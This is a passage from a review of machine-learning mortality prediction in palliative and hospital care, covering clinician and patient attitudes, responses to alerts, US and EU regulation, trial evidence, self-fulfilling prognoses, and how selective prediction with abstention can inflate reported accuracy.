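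Palliative care staff give similar answers. *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* (Ahmad, Mason and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews with six staff of a hospice in north-west England, who were asked how much trust they would need before letting an AI tool take over a routine task. One wanted "track record and experience". Another wanted software that would show what it had found and ask the clinician to confirm it. A third concern was that developers might test an algorithm on people unlike the hospice's patients, in which case good average accuracy would not be reassuring. Most of the six had never used AI at work, so they were mostly answering from expectation.

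Patients seem to leave the question of accuracy largely to their doctors. In *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models* (2023), Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues showed 15 patients with metastatic cancer, five relatives and ten oncologists a model's report on another, anonymous patient, including a predicted survival curve. Every patient and physician who finished the interview wanted the option of using the model. The oncologists worried about its accuracy, but the patients generally said they would trust the results completely if their own physician presented them. Patients also wanted to know if the model was being used in their care, and some reacted badly to seeing a median survival time.

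That is far from the Swedish public's demand for no missed emergencies. The Swedes were thinking about a system that sorts patients itself, and the cancer patients about a number their own doctor had already looked at. A Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues (2021) fits this reading. Its respondents cared most that physicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, then that the AI's advice is explainable, then that the system has been tested for discrimination. If patients rely on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, it matters a great deal whether doctors catch them.

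### What hospital doctors do with real alerts

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, analysed doctors' responses to real mortality alerts. Their health system uses a deep-learning model to find inpatients at high risk of death and prompt goals-of-care conversations. The alerts go to hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital care), who can record whether they agree. Between December 2020 and December 2024, hospitalists responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. They were more likely to disagree when the patient was younger or less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses such as COVID-19.

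Saleska and colleagues then tested whether the doctors' answers made the predictions more accurate. Starting from the programme's usual cut-off score of 25%, they compared two ways of narrowing the list: keeping only patients with scores of 50% or more, and keeping only patients whose doctors had agreed with the alert. Both predicted death within 30 days little better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.57. Relying on the doctors caught more of the patients who died but also kept more who survived, and its overall accuracy was lower.

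These AUCs are low partly because everyone on the list already had a high score. Each method also gives only a yes or a no, and the AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the doctors' answers can be estimated. If a tenth of the patients died within 30 days, an overall agreement rate of 84% and an AUC of 0.56 imply that doctors rejected about 5% of the alerts for patients who died and only about 17% of the alerts for patients who lived.

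An earlier study, *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain the difference between the two methods. It seems to describe the first months of the same programme, since the two studies share three researchers and a cut-off. It covered 168 flagged patients at a community hospital in St Louis. Half had scores of 0.39 or less, so raising the cut-off to 0.5 would have removed more than half of them, far more than the roughly one in six whom doctors reject.

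In the study by Chi and colleagues, the 168 flagged patients had an average score of 44%, but only 11 of them (7%) died within 30 days of admission. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model also counts discharge to hospice as an outcome. The team also excluded patients in intensive care and those who already had a palliative care consultation or limits on their treatment, many of whom were probably among the sickest. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the scores were too high for the patients whose doctors got a message.

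If the death rate stayed that low in later years, more than nine in ten of the alerts hospitalists agreed with were for patients who survived 30 days. As with the surprise question, the doctors were probably responding to how ill the patients were rather than forecasting death. The patients in St Louis were on average 79 and had several serious illnesses, which is reason enough to talk about their wishes. On this evidence, hospitalists will accept a 30-day PPV of around 10% for a prompt to have that conversation. Many of these patients may have died later in the year, so a one-year model with the same PPV would be a much less useful guide to who is seriously ill.

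### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

How often doctors reject a flag depends on what researchers ask them. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a pilot study, hospitalists agreed that all 42 flagged patients were at risk of dying in hospital. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, cancer clinicians judged a conversation in the coming week right for only 100 of 171 flagged patients. The table adds the Boston survey of primary care doctors and a trial of emails about cancer progression rather than predicted death.

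| What the doctors judged | Flags judged | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient at risk of dying in hospital? (pilot study) | 42 | 0% |
| Would you want a serious illness conversation? (Boston survey) | 145 | 15% |
| Do you agree with the alert? (Saleska and colleagues) | 1,830 | 16% |
| Is the patient likely to change treatment soon? (progression emails) | 254 | 17% |
| Is a conversation right for this patient in the coming week? (cancer clinicians) | 171 | 42% |

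A doctor can agree that a patient is at risk without agreeing to a difficult conversation within the week, because the conversation takes time and the patient may be between treatments or may have had it already. The 42% probably reflects timing more than the model's errors.

*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* examined why doctors disagreed with the software's flags. The software looked for signs that a patient's cancer was getting worse, and the researchers emailed the patient's physician when it found them. Of the 44 answers that disagreed, 27 apparently did so because the scans showed a mixed picture or slow or uncertain growth, which was the most common reason. Only one of the 44 was a clear false positive. A doctor who disagrees with a flag may therefore be judging an ambiguous case differently.

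The researchers sent 2,136 of these emails and got 254 answers (12%). Half of the physicians never answered, though none opted out. Saleska's 15.7% likewise covers only the alerts that doctors answered, so it leaves out any they rejected by ignoring them. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, even clinicians who got both predictions and reminders held a serious illness conversation in only about 15% of their encounters with high-risk patients, although some of those patients may already have had one.

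In Saleska's data, doctors who agreed with an alert went on to document a goals-of-care conversation, refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's code status much more often than doctors who disagreed. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the patients but couldn't adjust for doctors' existing plans, and a doctor who already meant to have the conversation would naturally agree with the alert. Still, disagreement probably works as a veto in practice. If the estimate of 95% is about right, doctors disagreed with the alerts for about one in twenty of the patients who died within the month.

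Doctors can also be quick to adopt a prediction. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* tested 51 oncologists on written cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists first estimated survival themselves, and 55% of their estimates were accurate by the standard of an established prognostic index. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points after they saw an estimate from a hypothetical model whose workings they couldn't inspect. The model was right in these cases, but the oncologists might have followed a bad one as readily.

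Clinicians' stated and actual tolerance may differ partly because an alert that suggests a conversation leaves the decision with them. A hospitalist who agrees with the alert can still decide against the conversation, whereas the Swedish respondents were imagining software that might send a heart attack patient home. Doctors might be less lenient about software that limited treatment. If they reject only about one in six alerts for patients who survive, a hospital can't rely on their review to make up for an inaccurate model where errors do serious harm.

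### How much abstention would clinicians accept?

No study seems to have asked clinicians how often a prognostic model may abstain. The closest survey evidence comes from *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, which asked 171 intensive care doctors about a planned tool to help them decide when to take a patient off continuous dialysis. Three quarters wanted each prediction to come with a percentage of certainty, and 95% thought it important to understand the criteria behind it. These answers show that doctors care how sure a model is, but not that they want it to withhold unsure predictions, because a doctor who can see the certainty can decide how much weight to give the prediction.

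Clinicians already work with systems that send no alerts about most patients. The St Louis team sent messages about at most four patients a day, starting with the highest scores. Staff accept this because no message usually means that a patient's risk is lower. Abstention means that the model's prediction is too uncertain to use. If an alert system sends nothing in either case, the doctor can't distinguish them. In St Louis, no message could mean that the patient had a low score, that the team had excluded the patient, or that four others had higher scores that day. The team probably seldom reached the limit, since 168 patients over about six months is little more than one per weekday.

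Hospitalists set aside about one in six of the alerts they answered, and they might not miss those predictions if the model withheld them. This gives only a rough idea of how often a model could abstain, because there is no reason to expect it to abstain on the same patients. The model's hardest cases may be the ones where doctors most want help. Clinicians interviewed by Krishnamurthy and colleagues thought ALERT would be most useful when prognosis was uncertain, as with patients newly diagnosed with metastatic cancer. A clinician who tolerates many false alarms could therefore still be annoyed by a model that abstains on a tenth of patients.

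### What US rules require

For a one-year mortality model in the United States, the first legal question is whether it counts as a medical device. A law of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as ECG traces.
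- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not dictate one.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't binding. The FDA still listed it as final in September.

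One of the FDA's examples is close to a one-year mortality model. It is software that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, using the patient's characteristics and published evidence, to help doctor and patient plan before the operation. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software. It does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can step up care immediately. The FDA treats the two differently because of urgency and the type of data, not accuracy.

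The FDA's new guidance is more lenient than the previous version. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease or condition as a specific output that failed the third condition, and the new text drops that statement. The blog also notes that the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules and could change its mind. The leniency applies when a single recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one, but the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge this.

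It is less clear how the FDA would treat a general model that uses the whole record. If the lung transplant software used data that clinicians don't generally understand and accept for that purpose, the FDA would regulate it. A neural network with 13,000 inputs drawn from billing codes might be regulated for the same reason. The fourth condition would also be difficult to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in validation, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. One of its examples is a mammogram follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool is a device because its developer doesn't disclose the inputs, the main variables behind each recommendation, or whether the validation data were independent of the training data.

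The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity, PPV or AUC. A model with an openly reported AUC of 0.65 could satisfy the fourth condition, but one with an AUC of 0.90 could not if its developer kept the details secret. The FDA comes closest to addressing abstention when it recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values to the user, but it doesn't recommend withholding a prediction when the data are poor.

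The FDA's main concern about users is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It warns that people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them. Failure to act matters for mortality models because they miss most deaths when alert thresholds are set so that hospitals have enough staff to respond. A doctor who gets used to alerts might stop raising the subject of dying with patients who don't trigger one.

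Being regulated as a device doesn't guarantee much evidence either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The FDA hasn't finalized its general guidance for AI devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it aims to do so over the coming year.

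### European law and research standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes a little further than the FDA's guidance but also gives no figure for acceptable accuracy. A mortality model that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would be a "high-risk" system under the act. Developers of such systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for the intended purpose, and state that accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Hospitals could then check the stated accuracy against their own patients, but the requirement leaves open who decides what is appropriate. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date, so hospitals in late 2026 can't yet rely on them.

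*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI, and that it is often unclear how much they consider users' preferences.

Research standards guide how people report and judge accuracy but set no minimum. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. It asks researchers to describe their patients, their handling of missing data and the model's performance. A paper could satisfy every item while reporting a model that is no better than chance. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's design or analysis is likely to have distorted its results, and whether its patients resemble the ones the reviewer cares about. It should catch problems such as choosing patients by working backwards from the date of death, as was done for the Stanford model of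 2018. A study with a low risk of bias can still describe an inaccurate model. The rating means only that a hospital can take the published accuracy seriously when comparing it with the threshold for its own use.

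## Does acting on the predictions improve care?

Hospitals and clinics that act on mortality predictions usually hold more conversations about care and arrange more palliative care consultations, but whether their patients fare better is much less certain. Two trials found less cancer treatment in patients' last two weeks of life, but hospice use hardly changed, and the one trial that reports quality of life in detail found no improvement. Most of these programmes would probably have gained more from getting clinicians and patients to follow up the flags they already had than from a more accurate model. Most of the tools predict death within six months or the need for palliative care, so this evidence applies only indirectly to one-year models.

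### The Penn oncology programme

The most thoroughly studied programme is at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. It uses a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model predicts death within 180 days from 559 inputs, including age, counts of diagnosis codes and recent laboratory results. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* gives its AUC as 0.89, and Penn's own validation study found a PPV of 45.2%.

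The lists clinicians received in the trial were less precise than that, because they could include anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that 35.2% of flagged patients had died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Flagged patients accounted for 56% of all deaths.

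*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* describes the first 20 weeks of the trial, in 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. The researchers put nine clinics into eight groups. All eight gave usual care for four weeks, and then two groups at a time started the programme, at four-week intervals. The algorithm scored patients throughout, but clinicians in groups that hadn't started didn't see the scores. The researchers could therefore compare high-risk patients whose clinicians got a prompt with those whose clinicians didn't.

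Once a group started, its clinicians got a weekly email comparing their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risks among those with appointments the following week. Clinicians who hadn't opted out also got a text message about the patient on the morning of each appointment.

Clinicians documented a conversation in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the programme and 15.2% after it started. The increase was 11.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences between clinics and periods. It mostly lasted, with rates of 3.4% before and 13.5% after over 40 weeks.

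The trial tested the whole package, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the predictions. Conversations with patients the algorithm had not flagged also rose, from 0.9% to 3.0% of encounters over the 40 weeks. There were so many of these patients that they accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations held after the clinics started. The list and the text messages can't have prompted those conversations directly, but the weekly emails may have, or clinicians may have got used to thinking about prognosis. The FDA worries that doctors will neglect patients who don't trigger an alert, whereas in this trial conversations with such patients became more common.

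Manz and colleagues also looked at the care of 1,188 patients who died. The share who got chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days was 10.4% (24 of 231) without the programme and 7.5% (72 of 957) with it. Treatment this late seldom helps and can make a patient's last days worse, so a fall is probably good. Other measures barely changed. About 12% of patients died in hospital in both periods. The share who spent time in intensive care in their last month was 17% without the programme and 16% with it, and the share who enrolled in hospice was 60% without it and 61% with it.

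The fall in late treatment is less certain than it looks. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.7, but after adjustment for clinic and time period it was 0.25, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.57. A stepped-wedge trial needs that adjustment, but a large part of the effect depends on it, and only 24 patients in the comparison group had the treatment. The raw fall was also smaller among flagged patients (8.3% to 7.2%) than among unflagged ones (12.9% to 6.3%), which would be surprising if the flags caused it. After adjustment, the fall was larger among flagged patients, but neither group's result is statistically significant on its own. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

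*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested two additions to Penn's lists and text messages: emails comparing clinicians with their peers, and a short questionnaire meant to prepare patients for the conversation. The trial enrolled 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. All the clinicians got reminders, and the additions were assigned at random. Within six months, clinicians had documented a conversation with 11.2% of patients when only reminders were used, 11.5% when one addition was used, and 14.1% when both were. The increase from using both could easily be close to zero. Neither palliative care referrals nor aggressive treatment near death differed significantly between the groups.

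More than 80% of these flagged patients had no documented conversation after six months. Some may not have needed one, since only 17.4% died during the study. Patients' reluctance to talk doesn't seem to be the main reason. About half of those who received the questionnaire answered it, and 88% of those who answered wanted to know "all the details" about their care.

### The hospital programmes

In the Palliative Connect pilot, the system triggered a palliative care consultation on the second hospital day for anyone whose predicted risk of dying within six months was 30% or more, unless the patient's team declined.

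*A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) describes a University of Missouri system that alerted staff when a random forest's score passed 50%. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports on the St. Louis programme whose alerts hospitalists mostly agreed with. By the end of 2024, the programme covered eight BJC HealthCare hospitals. At the Mayo Clinic, Wilson, Ramar and colleagues tested a tool that predicts the need for palliative care rather than death (*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*).

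| Programme | Comparison | Conversations and consultations | Outcomes for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative Connect | Eight weeks before and eight weeks after (272 admissions) | Consultations for 16% before and 63% after; advance care planning notes for 17% and 28% | None reported |
| Missouri | 16 weeks before and 43 weeks after, for patients with and without alerts | More advance directives at first; no gain in consultations or do-not-resuscitate orders | None reported |
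| St. Louis | 2021 and 2024, with no control group | Conversations in 1.2% and 6.7% of encounters; consultations in 2.2% and 3.6% | Ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 0.92 to 0.62 |
| Mayo Clinic | Stepped-wedge randomised trial in 12 nursing units | Consultation rate 44% higher | Fewer readmissions within 60 and 90 days (exploratory) |

In the Palliative Connect pilot, consultations rose from 22 among 138 admissions to 85 among 134, nearly quadrupling the rate. The researchers reported a 74% increase, apparently because they divided the increase by the later number instead of the earlier one. The trigger probably caused the increase, since consultations for lower-risk patients stayed at about 5%. But clinical teams accepted only 77 of the 134 triggered consultations (57%). Hospice referrals rose from 10% to 16%, which could be chance in a pilot this small, and changes in code status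 did not become more common.

Missouri is the clearest case in which poor accuracy may have been to blame. The model separated patients who died from survivors much less well than it had in development, and the health system withdrew it after 16 months. The researchers also list the design of the alerts and wider problems in the health system as possible causes, and the study can't show which mattered most. The one improvement, a rise in advance directive documentation, may have been partly a return to normal, because the rate had been falling steeply before the system started.

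In St. Louis, a staff member at each hospital coordinated the messages to doctors, who responded to 93% of them. Where the patient had no earlier goals-of-care conversation on record, 54% of the doctors who responded chose to hold one and another 24% asked the palliative care team to do it. That is a much better response than most alerts get, but the hospitals had also trained more than 300 clinicians and expanded their palliative care teams.

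The alerts probably don't explain all of the growth in conversations. The programme identified 13,976 patients in four years, about 3,500 a year, but the hospitals recorded conversations in about 9,500 more encounters in 2024 than in 2021. Unless most of the alerts came in 2024, many of the extra conversations were with patients who had no alert. Training may have prompted these conversations, or doctors may have started to document conversations they were already having.

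The drop in the mortality ratio is harder to credit to the programme, because conversations about goals are unlikely to prevent a third of deaths. Such ratios normally count only deaths in hospital, so the figure would fall if more patients left for hospice and died there. It would also fall if doctors recorded patients' illnesses more fully, because that raises the expected number of deaths. The pandemic may also have affected the 2021 figure. Without a control group, Saleska and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

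Wilson and colleagues have the strongest design of the four, though they analysed only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients in the randomised groups. The odds ratios for readmission were 0.75 at 60 days and 0.72 at 90 days. Mayo Clinic overstated these results as 25% and 28% reductions in readmissions when it announced a successor to the tool in 2026. If 30% of patients would otherwise return within 60 days, an odds ratio of 0.75 means about 24% do, a reduction of roughly a fifth. Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology, also credited the earlier tool with improving quality of life, an outcome the trial's abstract doesn't mention.

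### Where the benefit is lost

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in 15 Tennessee cancer clinics with 562 eligible patients. The algorithm flagged patients using a simple score based on national guidelines, with no machine learning. In seven of the clinics, chosen at random, flagged patients were referred to palliative care unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason. Clinicians in all 15 were already getting reports that compared their referral rates with their colleagues'. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in those seven clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% in the other eight.

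Of the 296 patients in the default-referral clinics, clinicians let the referral go ahead for 265. Of those, 166 agreed to a visit and 130 had one. If a better algorithm had led clinicians to accept every referral, and everything else had stayed the same, about 145 patients would have had a visit. If all 265 patients had agreed to a visit, about 207 would have had one. So more visits were lost after clinicians accepted the referral than because they opted out. Some patients may have declined because they felt well, which is partly a failure of the score, but only four gave a reason. The calculation also ignores patients who needed palliative care but whom the score missed.

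Among patients who died, 6 of 92 in the default-referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 in the other clinics, a difference of borderline significance. Late hospice referrals did not differ significantly. Quality of life was no better, but that result is weak because only 78 patients answered any follow-up survey.

Hospitals can get a similar increase in consultations without a prediction model. Penn LDI summarises a trial in 11 hospitals that ordered palliative care consultations by default for older inpatients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The default raised the share of patients who got a consultation from 16.6% under usual care to 43.9%, and length of stay was about the same. Much of the increase in the Palliative Connect pilot may therefore have come from the default order. Katherine Courtright, who led both the pilot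 and the trial, says in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that "Predictive models on their own do not improve care." A model could still choose patients better than a list of diagnoses, but none of these trials compared the two.

Accuracy matters more when few patients need help and somebody has to check every flag. Mayo Clinic researchers also piloted a palliative care model in primary care, on a population of about 118,000. Each week, specialists reviewed the records of the 40 patients with the highest scores. They judged a consultation appropriate in only 18% of cases, though many of the other patients were in hospital that week or had doctors who were already meeting their needs. The specialists then messaged primary care doctors about 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72 of them, and 37 had one before the pilot ended. A better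 model would have saved the specialists a lot of reading, but about three quarters of the patients they had confirmed as suitable still went without a consultation during the pilot.

Larger trials should give better evidence on outcomes. One is due to enrol more than 78,000 inpatients at 48 American hospitals whose predicted risk of dying within a year is at least 70%. It will compare usual care with palliative care from specialists and from ordinary hospital clinicians with extra training. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) describes another, in six Penn hospitals. Clinicians must choose whether to provide palliative care themselves, call a specialist or wait, and the main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over six months. The trial was due to enrol 16,000 patients and finish in June 2026.

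### The self-fulfilling prognosis

If doctors withhold treatment because a model flagged a patient, and the patient dies for lack of it, the death counts as a correct prediction. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026), in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, call this a self-fulfilling prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed with their radiotherapy example that a model's AUC can rise while patients die needlessly. More familiar measures of accuracy can improve in the same way.

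Of the 1,000 patients from the Sherbrooke test, the best model flagged 100, and 63 of those died. Suppose doctors see the flags and limit treatment for some of the 37 who would have lived, and 10 of those die as a result.

| | Doctors don't see the flags | Doctors act on the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 63 | 73 |
| Deaths among the 900 not flagged | 107 | 107 |
| PPV | 63% | 73% |
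| Sensitivity | 37% | 41% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, and the only difference is 10 extra deaths. A hospital that monitored these three measures would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

As in the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal the extra deaths, but retraining the model on the new data would hide them again. Retraining could also harm patients just below the alert threshold. Many models can't learn a sudden jump in risk exactly at the threshold, so they would raise the predicted risk of these patients too, and some would then be flagged and perhaps get less treatment.

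Retraining can also change what the inputs mean. The Stanford cancer model's inputs include codes for palliative care visits, which normally reflect clinicians' judgment. If a hospital uses the model's flags to arrange those visits, the codes will partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

Alerts can make a model seem more accurate than it is, even if they harm nobody. The St. Louis model, like the New York models, counts either death or discharge to hospice as the outcome. If an alert leads to a conversation and the patient then chooses hospice, the prediction counts as correct even if the patient lives for many more months.

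A helpful model can also look less accurate than it is, because when a flag leads to treatment that saves the patient, the prediction counts as a false alarm. If the doctors in the example had instead saved 10 of the 63 patients, the PPV would have fallen to 53%, and the hospital might have withdrawn a model that was helping patients. This effect probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy at Missouri, because the alerts there hardly changed patients' care.

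The limited evidence on prompts to discuss care is mildly reassuring. In the Tennessee trial, 31.1% of patients in the default-referral clinics died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7% in the others, but a trial of that size could have missed an increase in deaths of five or six percentage points. Using predictions to limit treatment is more dangerous, and none of these trials tested it.

Published studies rarely describe how a tool guards against self-fulfilling prognoses. Mora-Delgado and colleagues applied PALLI-AI, a 22-item checklist for designing and reporting AI tools in palliative care, to four published studies. These covered a deep-learning prognostic model, a randomised trial of a decision-support tool, a language model that finds records of care planning, and a symptom-monitoring app. Of the 73 ratings that applied, they judged only 10 fully reported. Where the relevant items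 applied, no study adequately described a safeguard against self-fulfilling prognoses, how the researchers handled data missing near the end of life, or who was accountable for the tool and checked whether its accuracy drifted. The sample is very small, and Mora-Delgado and colleagues did the ratings themselves. The research teams may also have had safeguards that they didn't report.

### How to detect it

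To find out whether flags change who dies, researchers need to compare flagged patients whose doctors see the flag with flagged patients whose doctors don't. Before launch, a hospital can start by running the model for some months without showing anyone the scores, to measure how many flagged patients die when nobody acts on them. If more die after launch, the rise could still have other causes, such as sicker patients or a bad flu season.

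A stepped-wedge trial with silent scoring, like Penn's, handles this better, because some clinics are still in the silent period while others get alerts. Manz and colleagues give the death rate of flagged patients only for the trial as a whole, but such a trial could report it separately for patients with and without alerts. Clinicians would later get alerts about some patients flagged in the silent period, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

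A hospital could also withhold the alert for a random share of flagged patients. This would show most clearly whether alerts improve care, and the patients without alerts would provide data for testing and retraining the model that the alerts hadn't affected. Withholding alerts would be hard to defend if they clearly helped patients, but so far there is little evidence that they do. The larger obstacle is the number of patients needed. A trial would need about 1,500 flagged patients in each group to detect a rise in deaths from 35% to 40%, and Penn's clinics flagged 2,261 in 40 weeks.

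Hospitals that won't withhold alerts can compare patients on either side of the cut-off. In St. Louis, patients with scores of 24% and 26% have nearly the same prognosis, but only a score of 26% can trigger an alert. If the death rate changed abruptly at 25%, the alerts would be the most likely cause. This method needs many patients with scores close to the cut-off, and the result might not apply to patients with much higher scores.

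None of these designs alone can show whether extra deaths are a harm. A patient who has an honest conversation may decide against another stay in intensive care and die sooner, at home, as she wished. Researchers also need to know whether patients got the care they wanted, which Mora-Delgado and colleagues describe as the most important outcome in research on serious illness. Researchers in the Tennessee trial came closest to measuring this by asking patients whether they felt heard and understood. They found no significant difference between the two groups of clinics.

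## How does a model abstain, and how much accuracy does that buy?

Abstaining can make a model much more accurate on the patients who still get a prediction. But in a one-year mortality model, much of that gain can come from making no prediction for the patients most likely to die, who are the ones the hospital wants to find.

### A predictor and a selection rule

An abstaining model adds a selection rule to the usual predictor. The predictor estimates each patient's risk, and the rule accepts or withholds that estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the pair as (f, g), where f(x) is the prediction for patient x, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives the prediction and 0 if it abstains. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of abstaining to work by Chow and by Hellman in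 1970 and earlier.

Coverage is the share of patients for whom g(x) = 1. The error rate among those patients is the selective risk:

selective risk = (wrong predictions among accepted patients) / (accepted patients).

If a model makes predictions for 700 of 1,000 patients and 35 of those predictions are wrong, its coverage is 70%, its selective risk is 5% and its selective accuracy is 95%. "Risk" here means the chance that a prediction is wrong, not the chance of death.

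The selection rule usually makes the model abstain when a confidence score falls below a cut-off. The simplest score is the probability of the likelier outcome, which is the larger of p and 1 − p for a patient with a predicted risk p. For the 79-year-old woman with a 38% risk, the model predicts survival with 62% confidence. For a patient with a 3% risk, the confidence is 97%. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and a plot of selective risk against coverage is the *risk–coverage curve*. If the score identifies wrong predictions well, the error rate falls steadily as the model abstains on more patients. If the score is unrelated to which predictions are wrong, abstaining is like dropping patients at random, and the curve is flat.

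### What selective accuracy can hide

Suppose a well-calibrated model scores 10,000 patients. It estimates a 3% risk of dying within the year for 7,000 of them, 15% for 2,000 and 49% for 1,000. The three groups have 210, 300 and 490 deaths, or 1,000 in all. The table compares four ways of using the model.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Deaths flagged | Deaths with no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
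| Predict survival for everyone | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Predict survival for the 3% and 15% groups, abstain on the 49% group | 90% | 94% | 0 | 490 |
| Predict survival for the 3% group, abstain on the rest | 70% | 97% | 0 | 790 |
| Predict survival for the 3% group, flag the 49% group, abstain on the 15% group | 80% | 91% | 490 | 300 |

Abstaining on everyone outside the 3% group cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%, and a developer could truthfully report 97% accuracy at 70% coverage. But the model predicts survival for all 7,000 patients who get a prediction, and 790 of the 1,000 deaths are among the 3,000 who get none.

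The last policy has a lower selective accuracy, 91% (7,280 of 8,000 predictions), because its predictions for the 49% group are right only about half the time. But it is the only one of the four that identifies any patients who will die, and its PPV of 49% is more than enough to justify a prompt to discuss care. If the model predicted survival for these 1,000 patients instead, its selective accuracy would rise slightly, to 91.25%, but it would identify no one who will die. A hospital that chose between the policies by selective accuracy would choose the third.

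Sensitivity can also mislead when it is calculated only over patients with a prediction. Under the last policy, the model flags 490 of the 700 deaths among these patients, a sensitivity of 70%, but only 49% of all 1,000 deaths. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of withdrawing from university courses, calculates sensitivity over all students, including those on whom the model abstained. Mortality studies should do the same, because the system also failed to find the patients who died without a prediction.

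Most hospital alert systems already abstain in one direction, because unlike a two-sided abstaining model, they never tell a doctor that a patient is at low risk. A system that sends alerts only for the 49% group makes a prediction for 1,000 patients and none for the other 9,000, so its coverage is 10% and its selective accuracy is its PPV, 49%. Measured the same way, the best Sherbrooke model had a coverage of 10% and a selective accuracy of 63%. The patients with no alert include some at 3% risk and some at 15%. In the example, 510 of the patients with no alert die.

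The student study contrasts alerts for a fixed share of people at the highest risk with abstention by confidence. For mortality, the two can conflict. An alert system with room for 1,000 patients would start with the 49% group, while a model that abstains by confidence would drop that group first because its predictions for those patients are the least certain.

### Putting a price on abstention

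The table treats every error alike. A hospital can instead give each mistake a cost, and give abstaining a cost too. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a patient who survives, C_FN the cost of calling a patient low risk who then dies, and d the cost of abstaining. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are:

- flag: (1 − p) × C_FP
- call low risk: p × C_FN
- abstain: d

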